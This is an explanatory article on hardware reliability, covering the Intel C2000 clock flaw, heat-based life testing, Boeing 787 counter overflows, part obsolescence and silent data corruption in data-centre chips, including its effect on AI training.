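In *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required*, Smith (2017) explains how one minor circuit could disable a whole device. Intel launched the C2000 in 2013 for network equipment, storage devices and small servers. The chip sends a clock signal to the Low Pin Count bus, a slow connection for simple devices such as serial ports. Most manufacturers also used this bus to reach the memory that holds the start-up program. If the clock stops, the processor cannot read that program and the device will not start. Manufacturers solder the C2000 to the circuit board, so they have to replace the whole board.

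Intel blamed a circuit element that degraded faster than it should have under heavy use. Heat and workload speed up this kind of wear, so some chips would outlast the devices they were in. According to *Clock Signal Component Issue*, a customer notice from the network equipment maker Cisco, failures could begin after about 18 months of use and would become noticeably more common from the third year. Nobody could detect a failing unit in advance. Cisco never named the supplier, but Smith found that all the evidence pointed to Intel's C2000.

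The affected equipment ranged from home storage boxes to hardware for large networks. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Cisco*, an early list of affected products, includes the IR809 and IR829, rugged routers for vehicles and industrial sites. Losing a home storage box is an inconvenience, but a router failure in an ambulance or at an electricity substation could delay an emergency response.

### Who paid for the dead routers

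Intel set money aside for the problem and later corrected the chip itself, in a version that ServeTheHome's *Intel Atom C2000 C0 Stepping Fixing the AVR54 Bug* describes. Until then, most equipment makers relied on a circuit board change that could protect a working device but not repair one that had already failed.

Cisco took a charge of $125 million for the expected replacements, according to CRN's *Cisco CFO Doesn't Anticipate Any Massive Revenue Impact From Faulty Clock Components*. That is about a quarter of what the Pentium's division fault cost Intel. Cisco would not say whether it would seek compensation from its supplier, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cost Intel covered.

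Cisco offered free replacements, even for units that still worked, if the product had been under warranty on 16 November 2016 or had a hardware service contract dated no later than 27 July 2019. But it did not pay anyone to install them, even for customers who had bought on-site support. Customers had to move memory and expansion cards into the new units, transfer licences and plan for downtime. A hypothetical company that spent two hours on each of 500 routers, at $100 an hour, would pay $100,000 to install the replacements. CRN's *Everything You Need To Know About The Faulty Clock Component Flame-Out* reports that Cisco's resellers expected months of work and some downtime for customers.

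Many companies install routers in pairs and start both on the same day. Wear makes both more likely to fail in the same year, but not at the same moment. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If a replacement takes two days to arrive, the chance that the second router fails during the wait is about 1 in 1,800. If high demand for replacements stretches the wait to two months, the chance rises to about 1 in 60. Cisco warned that replacement orders might be delayed, and it gave priority to the units that had run longest.

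WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Updates Apollo Lake* reports reliability problems with the same kind of bus in two later Intel chip families, Bay Trail and Apollo Lake. Tesla switched to an Apollo Lake processor in March 2018, when it stopped using the computer with the 8-gigabyte chip. The affected models include Celeron chips for ordinary computers, so the report does not show that Tesla's version had the fault.

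### What six weeks of heat can show

Chipmakers cannot test a chip for ten years before selling it, so they use heat to age it faster. The usual standard for car chips is AEC-Q100, from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry body. In its main life test, chips that must work at up to 125°C run at that temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The test uses 77 chips from each of three production lots, and all 231 must pass.

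Engineers convert the test hours into hours of normal use with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions:

speed-up = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the wear depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, E/k is about 8,120. A chip in normal use at 55°C is at 328 kelvin, and one in the test is at 398 kelvin. The difference between 1/328 and 1/398 is 0.000536. Multiplying this by E/k gives about 4.35, so the speed-up is e^4.35, or about 78. The 1,000 hours of testing are therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

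Together, the 231 chips complete the equivalent of about 17.9 million hours. For flight software, 95% confidence required about 3 failure-free hours for every hour in the claimed time between failures. Chipmakers often settle for 60% confidence, for which the multiplier is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. If no chip fails, the failure rate is below

0.92 / 17.9 million ≈ 51 per billion hours

or 51 FIT. At 95% confidence, the same result supports only a claim of about 167 FIT.

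Both calculations depend heavily on the activation energy, which differs between kinds of wear.

| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Use at 55°C represented by the test | Upper limit at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 177 FIT |
| 0.7 | 8.9 years | 51 FIT |
| 0.9 | 31 years | 15 FIT |

The FIT figures also assume that the chips fail at a constant rate, which is wrong for parts that wear out. A chip that works for nine years and fails in the tenth would pass the test. Even if one chip in 200 would fail within the nine years, there would be a 31% chance that all 231 chips tested would pass, because the sample is too small to catch a rare weakness reliably. In a million cars with one such chip each, 5,000 chips would fail within those nine years.

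A third assumption is that the chips in the test are similar to those sold later and do the same work. AEC-Q100 does not apply to office routers, but chipmakers run similar heat tests on other products. If the C2000's clock circuit had aged with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a six-week test at 125°C should have revealed a fault that appears after three years. The test may not have put enough load on the circuit, or the wear may have depended more on voltage than on heat. Some kinds of wear speed up very little in a hot chip, and a few can slow down.

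This test also cannot show that a chip is reliable enough to perform a critical aircraft function on its own. To support a claim of 1 FIT, even at 60% confidence, a manufacturer would have to run about 11,800 chips for the same six weeks without a failure.

### The counter that could shut down a Boeing 787's generators

Heat tests can't reveal when a software counter will overflow, because heat doesn't make software age faster. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. According to the order, published in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then go into a fail-safe mode and stop its generator from supplying power.

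The FAA does not give the counter's format, but the number of days matches a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second almost exactly. One of the 32 bits records whether the number is positive or negative, which leaves 31 for its size. The highest possible value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Dividing by 100 gives the time in seconds, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

2,147,483,647 / 100 / 86,400 ≈ 248.55 days

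One hundredth of a second later, the counter flips to −2,147,483,648. A program that compares the current time with an earlier one would calculate that the clock had jumped back 497 days and could well treat that as a serious malfunction.

The 787 has four main control units for its engine generators, which protects it if one unit breaks down. But all four ran the same software and started counting when they received power. If a technician switched them on together, they would all reach the limit together, perhaps during a landing, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft. In the beta-factor model of shared failures, beta for this fault would be 1.0, meaning that it would affect all the units. By contrast, worn clock circuits in two identical routers would probably fail weeks or months apart.

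Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. Airliners rarely stay powered for eight months without a break, so the risk on any particular flight was small. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss the overflow, because the program can run every line of its code in the first minute, long before the counter reaches its limit. An engineer who suspected the fault could start the counter at 2,147,480,000, and it would reach its limit in 36 seconds instead of 248 days.

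Until Boeing had new software ready, airlines had to switch the aircraft off every 120 days, much as phone owners restart a faulty phone. Each shutdown took an hour of labour, or $85. An airline could miss one and still have eight days to spare before the counter overflowed. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software, at about $425 in labour for each of the 55 US aircraft affected. Airlines had until November 2019 to install it, four and a half years after the first order. A 64-bit counter would have avoided the problem, since it would take nearly 3 billion years to overflow.

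The 787 has had other faults that depend on how long the power has been on. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) refers to a 2016 order about the flight control modules. In March 2020 the FAA issued another order about the network that carries flight data.

| System | Time powered on | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control modules | 22 days | All three reset at the same time |
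| Check for out-of-date flight data | 51 days | The check stops working |
| Generator control units | 248 days | All main generators stop supplying power |

The 22-day and 51-day faults seem more worrying, because an aircraft is much more likely to stay powered for a few weeks than for eight months. The 51-day fault would be dangerous only if a network switch also failed. Both pilots could then see the wrong altitude or airspeed, with no sign of an error. A 32-bit count of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, which made Windows 95 freeze. That is close to 51 days but does not match it, so the 51-day fault may have had a different cause.

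### Machines that outlast their parts

A car or power plant can also outlast the supply of its spare parts. Chipmakers stop selling most chips after some years, usually with notice so that customers can place a final order. To place that order, a customer has to guess how many spares a machine will need for the rest of its life.

Suppose a plant has 200 controllers, each with a failure rate of 1,500 FIT, and wants to keep them running for 20 years. The expected number of failures is

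200 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 ≈ 53

About 65 spares would give the plant a 95% chance of having enough. But this calculation, like the heat test, assumes a constant failure rate. If the controllers had a part that wore out after 15 years, the plant might need 200 spares in a short time. Identical spares would have the same weakness, so a C2000 board from the original batch might last only a few years after replacing a worn one.

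Tesla's recall shows that a manufacturer may have to keep supplying parts for a discontinued computer for years. In 2021 a parts shortage forced the company to carry out the repairs in phases. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V035* (2026) covers the progress of the repairs since then.

| End of year | Cars repaired or checked | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 41,441 | 31% |
| 2022 | 83,562 | 62% |
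| 2023 | 103,698 | 77% |
| 2024 | 112,637 | 83% |
| 2025 | 117,716 | 87% |

Almost five years after the recall began, 17,235 cars still had no recorded repair, and Tesla had dealt with only about 5,000 during 2025. Some of the unrepaired cars have probably been scrapped, although the report lists none as removed. Some owners may see no reason to visit a garage while the screen still works. Tesla has forecast that nearly all the original chips will have failed by 2028, ten years after it stopped fitting them to new cars. Tesla can use a newer memory chip on the replacement board, but a supplier of aircraft or reactor equipment may have to repeat tests and get approval before making a similar change.

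When a chip is discontinued, buyers often turn to independent dealers, where counterfeits are more common. A dishonest dealer can take a used chip from a scrapped circuit board, clean it and print a new date on it. The chip is genuine and may pass a quick electrical test, but part of its life has been used up. If a flash chip rated for 3,000 cycles had already used 2,000, it would last less than two years at 1.4 cycles a day. Buying only from the manufacturer or its authorised distributors avoids most of this risk, but once their stock runs out, the buyer has to inspect parts from other sources much more carefully or redesign the board.

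Having to search for old parts can be a reason to replace a whole system, as it probably was at the Limerick nuclear plant. The new digital system there will eventually have the same problem, probably sooner than the old one did, because processors go out of production faster than simple relays and resistors.

Software support can end while the hardware still works. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, although many computers that ran it could not run Windows 11. The company supports one edition for industrial equipment until 2032, but a hospital scanner or factory machine may last longer. Boeing's offer of free software for the 787's generator units was limited to eight years from December 2015, although an airliner can fly for 30 years. The limit probably mattered little, because US airlines had to install the software by 2019.

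Software still works after its support ends, and keeping an older version can be sensible, as it was for the US airlines that did so on their 737s. The danger is greater for equipment on a network, because attackers keep finding weaknesses that nobody will fix. Disconnecting the equipment, as Browns Ferry did with its pump drives, removes most of the danger. A router needs a network to work, so its owner has to replace it when support ends, even if every chip inside still works.

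## Silent errors in data-centre chips

When the memory chip in a Tesla wore out, the screen went black and the driver knew something was wrong. A defective processor can instead keep running and return wrong answers without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. About one server processor in 1,000 has a defect that can cause it. Most computer owners will never have such a chip, but a company that trains an AI model on 10,000 chips will probably use several.

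The problem became widely known in 2021. Google's engineers described "mercurial cores", parts of a processor that occasionally calculate wrongly. According to tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), the engineers traced corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and deleted data to these cores. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described a processor fault that left rows missing from a database.

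### How a defective circuit passes its tests

A signal inside a processor must pass through a chain of transistors before the next tick of the clock. At 3 billion ticks a second, it has 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Suppose the signal takes 300 picoseconds to pass through the longest chain in a circuit that adds numbers, and one weak transistor adds another 20.

| Condition | Sound chip | Chip with a weak transistor |
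|---|---|---|
| Normal voltage and temperature | 300 picoseconds | 320 picoseconds |
| Heat or low voltage slows the circuit by 5% | 315 picoseconds | 336 picoseconds |

The defective chip works under normal conditions. In the second row, its signal arrives 3 picoseconds late, so the next circuit may read an old value.

Whether a delay causes an error also depends on the numbers being added. Adding 1 to 9,990 changes one digit, but adding 1 to 9,999 carries through all of them. Binary addition works in a similar way, and in a simple adder only a long carry passes through the whole chain of circuits. With other numbers the signal has time to spare, so the delay does no harm. Test specialists quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* say that weak transistors and poor connections are the usual sources, and that some defects appear in the cold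 and others in heat.

To catch such a chip, a factory would have to test it with the right numbers at the right voltage and temperature. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Google's Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that chipmakers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical. Other chips pass because their defect has not yet developed. Of the defective chips that Google sent back for analysis, 29% failed tests they had previously passed. For another 36%, the makers could not reproduce the fault. Google chose unusual cases to send back, so these percentages may not hold for defective chips in general.

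### What "one in 1,000" counts

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million reach data centres with a defect the factory missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 of those can corrupt data silently. The number Google had found ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms.

These figures count defective chips, not wrong results. In a 2024 post for SIGARCH, a computer architecture society, Dimitris Gizopoulos pointed out that nobody knew how many silent errors occurred each day. He considered the problem real but thought some speakers exaggerated it.

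A year later, Google's study found that processors already known to corrupt data produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,220 hours (51 days). If one chip in 1,000 erred at that rate and the rest never erred, the average over all chips would be 820 FIT. The true average could be much higher, because a few very bad chips would raise it without changing the median.

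The chance that a job on *n* randomly chosen chips includes at least one of these defective chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Chips in the job | Chance of at least one defective chip | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

At Google's median rate, the ten defective chips in the last row would together give a wrong result about once every five days. Even if testing beforehand removed nine in ten of the defective chips, a job on 10,000 chips would still have a 63% chance of using at least one defective chip.

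The first row assumes that chips in personal computers are defective as often as server chips, but there is little public evidence for this. If they are, 100 million computer owners have 100,000 defective chips between them. Most people with a defective chip would probably blame the software for a wrong result, if they noticed it.

### Which calculations go wrong

A defect in some circuits is more likely to crash a program than to corrupt its results. To compare circuits, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, simulated about 225,000 faulty processors based on five real designs. In each one they fixed the output of a single logic gate at 0 or 1, then ran 30 programs to the end. (They put the total at 67.5 million runs, although 30 programs on 225,000 processors comes to 6.75 million.)

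Faults in the circuits that add whole numbers rarely caused silent errors. Programs use these adders to work out where data is stored, so a wrong sum tends to send the program to an invalid address and crash it. Faults in vector units, which do the same calculation on several numbers at once, caused silent errors far more often because the results usually go straight into the output.

Tests on real processors at Meta showed the same pattern. Vector units that multiply numbers with fractional parts produced roughly 1,400 to 4,600 times as many silent errors as the most reliable adders. This is worrying for AI because its computation consists largely of such multiplications. But the tests deliberately overworked each unit, and Meta kept its actual defect rates confidential, so outsiders can use the results to compare circuits but not to calculate how often any of them fails.

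*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Google, is the largest detailed study of defective servers. It tested more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn from use because they behaved suspiciously. Its tool runs many of an ordinary program's instructions twice and compares the answers.

A faulty circuit often gives different answers when it runs the same calculation twice, because the chip's internal state and voltages change between the two attempts. In 24% of the errors caught on a group of closely studied servers, both answers were wrong, but in different ways. The tool identified 100 defective servers. In programs that also had their own checks on the final output, it found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 found by those checks.

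These faults were also hard to reproduce. The researchers isolated the failing instructions and ran them in a loop for 100 hours, using the original inputs where they had them. Only one server produced the error again. Reproducing the error on the others required the preceding instructions, and often the whole program. Six of 20 servers that had previously failed a test never produced an error in this study, despite more than 2,000 hours of testing on each. All the servers were already suspected of being faulty, so the study provides little evidence about defects that existing methods miss.

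### Testing chips in service

Since factory tests miss these chips, data-centre owners keep testing after installation. Meta describes three methods.

| Method | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner tests a server during repairs or upgrades | Minutes per test, with each server tested every 45 to 60 days | Errors between tests |
| Ripple runs short tests beside normal work | Milliseconds to seconds per test, covering all servers within days | Faults that need longer or more varied tests |
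| Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in software crashes and other exceptions | No testing time | Probably chips whose errors never cause an exception |

Meta (2022) compared Fleetscanner and Ripple. Of the defects that Meta found, Ripple detected 70% in 15 days, and Fleetscanner took six months to detect the same ones. Only Fleetscanner detected another 23%, and only Ripple detected the remaining 7%. These shares exclude any defects that both tests missed. Google's engineers several times thought their tests were nearly complete because they were finding fewer bad chips, but then found many more with further tests.

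Neither method takes much computer time. Fleetscanner's tests had used about 4 billion seconds over roughly three years, as much as 42 servers running tests full-time. Ripple used about 100 million seconds a month, as much as 38 servers. The bigger burdens are probably longer maintenance and the work of keeping Ripple from slowing down other programs.

More frequent testing gives a defective chip less time to produce wrong results. If a chip becomes defective at a random moment between tests 60 days apart, it runs for 30 days on average before the next test. At Google's median rate, it would produce about 0.6 wrong results in that time. With weekly tests it would produce 0.07, if the first test catches the defect.

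Hardware Sentinel uses crashes to find faulty chips, because a chip that corrupts data often crashes programs too. Meta reports that it does 41% better than methods based on testing, but Meta was assessing its own tool. Google has published more detail about a similar method. Google suspects a processor core if, for example, the operating system crashes at least five times in 30 days and at least 80% of the crashes happen on that core. The crashes must also occur in several parts of the operating system, since repeated crashes in one place suggest a software bug. More than 70% of the cores Google identified this way turned out to corrupt data silently.

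Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, are harder to test. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard short tests at the Chinese company ByteDance missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. In the 23 defective GPUs studied, the faults often appeared with age and only with particular data. ByteDance now repeats the actual training calculation, with the same data, on suspected chips, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

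### Calculating everything twice

Aircraft such as the 737 MAX carry a second computer to check the first. But a data centre that did all its work twice would need twice as many chips, and checks that need fewer chips miss some errors.

| Check | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Repeat arithmetic instructions and compare every result | 122% more running time |
| Repeat them but compare only every eighth result | 56% more running time |
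| Build duplicate circuits into the chip | Over 100% more area and energy for those circuits |
| Repeat only training steps that look wrong | About 1% more running time |

The first two rows come from Vavelidou and colleagues, who found that comparing fewer results still identified nearly all the defective servers in their closely studied group. A data-centre owner who wants to remove bad chips needs to catch only one error from each, but protecting a patient or a bank balance requires catching every error that matters before anyone uses the result.

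Occasional checking can also be slow to find defective chips. When Google checked 1% of the running time of AI training jobs, known defective chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours checked. At that rate, checking 1% of a chip's work would catch an error about once every 12 years. It would quickly find chips that err many times an hour, but the typical defective chip could be retired before it was caught.

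### Training AI on faulty machines

An AI model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the chips calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. Large training jobs combine gradients from thousands of chips, so a mistake on one chip can affect the whole model.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference came from faulty hardware.

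The errors came in bursts and varied greatly between machines. Even on the worst machine, the gradient was off by at most 5.1% of its size in any step. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss, the usual measure of progress, looked the same on faulty and healthy machines, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the errors. The models' weights nevertheless drifted apart.

Models with different weights can still be similarly accurate. In a further test, the researchers trained an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions. On mathematics questions, models from the faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model up to 42% of the time, but their accuracy was similar. Changing only the order of the training data changed 57% of the answers. However, one faulty machine produced a model that got every question wrong on a reading-comprehension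 test, because an error near the end of training had ruined its weights. The healthy machine's model scored 91%.

Each model in this study trained entirely on one faulty machine, so it was exposed to far more errors than a model trained on thousands of mostly sound chips. But the runs were short, so the study could have missed damage that builds up over months.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on one GPU at the Technical University of Berlin. They deliberately created faults by flipping bits in the numbers the GPU was multiplying. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. One such flip can turn a gradient value of about one millionth into 0.0625, which is 65,536 times as large.

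The main experiment introduced a fault every 100 steps on average, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the models were only as good as fault-free models after 6,000 to 7,000, a loss of 30 to 40 steps per fault. When the program was changed to repeat any step with unusually large changes in the weights, the models matched the fault-free result, and running time rose by about 1%.

The experiments switched the injected fault off before repeating a step, whereas a defect in a real chip would still be there. The Stanford and Google results make this less worrying, because they show that a real defect often gives a different answer the second time. The injected faults were also far more frequent than faults in real training, and nobody has shown that 30 to 40 steps is the right figure for a large job. *TrainSDC* (2026), which also injects faults, found that some large errors fade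 as training continues while others do lasting damage.

### The cost in training time

Reports from real training jobs give broadly similar rates. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent errors during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which would be one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The figure of five days calculated earlier from Google's test results is fairly close, although one incident may involve many wrong results.

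Silent errors cause only a small share of interruptions. Synopsys' *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* gives 419 unexpected interruptions for the same Llama 3 period, so the six from silent errors made up 1.4%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on useful training. The 3% lost to all causes comes to about 630,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

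If silent errors caused 1.4% of that loss, they cost about $18,000. The online detector in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* slows training by 0.86%, so using it would have cost about $360,000. On these figures, detection is worth paying for only if it prevents something worse than ordinary interruptions.

A detector for silent errors might pay for itself. If an unnoticed error forced a company to discard two weeks of work on 9,600 GPUs, the loss would be about $6.5 million, and the detector would cover its cost if it prevented one such loss in every 18 jobs. Meta warns that corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to notice, but it gives no measured example of the time lost. The case for detection therefore depends mainly on how often such losses happen, and there is little public evidence about that.

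Most of the evidence comes from companies with a stake in the findings. Google and Meta buy chips and would benefit if manufacturers tested them more thoroughly, though they have published a lot of detail. Claims from companies that sell testing products deserve more caution. An executive of proteanTecs, which sells chip monitors, says in Semiconductor Engineering that its product can predict failures and completely avoid them, but gives no data. The same article attributes about 80% of silent errors to defects present from the start, also without a source. Google's returned chips suggest a lower share, since about half of those with a known defect had developed it after leaving the factory. In @Scale's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, the chipmaker NVIDIA calls the effect of silent errors on large AI systems "poorly understood".

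### When a wrong answer can hurt someone

Data-centre chips can become safety-critical when hospitals, carmakers or factories use their results. Suppose a hospital network sends a million scans a year to an AI model, and each scan takes one second on one chip. At an average of 820 FIT, silent errors would affect about one scan every 4,400 years. If the model missed a disease in 1% of scans because of its ordinary limitations, it would make 10,000 mistakes a year.

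This average is reassuring only if the work is spread over many chips. Some of the servers that Vavelidou and colleagues tested produced more than 1,000 errors an hour. A chip that bad, processing 3,600 scans an hour, could affect more than a quarter of them. Many of the errors might not change a diagnosis, but the hospital would have no warning. It could process urgent scans again on a second machine, which would double the computing cost for those scans only.

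The computers that control a car's brakes need their own redundancy because they cannot wait for a distant server to check their answers. Errors in a data centre can still affect the car if its software is trained there. A random hardware failure during training could leave a systematic fault in the finished model, which the manufacturer would then copy into every car. Tests would easily catch a model that gets every answer wrong, but they could miss one that fails only in rare situations. Ordinary training can also produce that kind of fault.

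In a factory, the danger from a silent error depends on what else can stop an accident. If a data centre sets the temperature of a furnace and a separate switch cuts the heat at a safe limit, a wrong setting may only spoil a batch. Without the switch, the data centre's chip is part of a safety function. The average rate for such chips, 820 FIT, would fall within the range for SIL 2 even if every wrong output were dangerous. But a typical defective chip, at 820,000 FIT, has 82 times the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level. A cloud provider may not know that a customer's program controls a furnace, so the furnace's designer has to make sure there is an independent switch.
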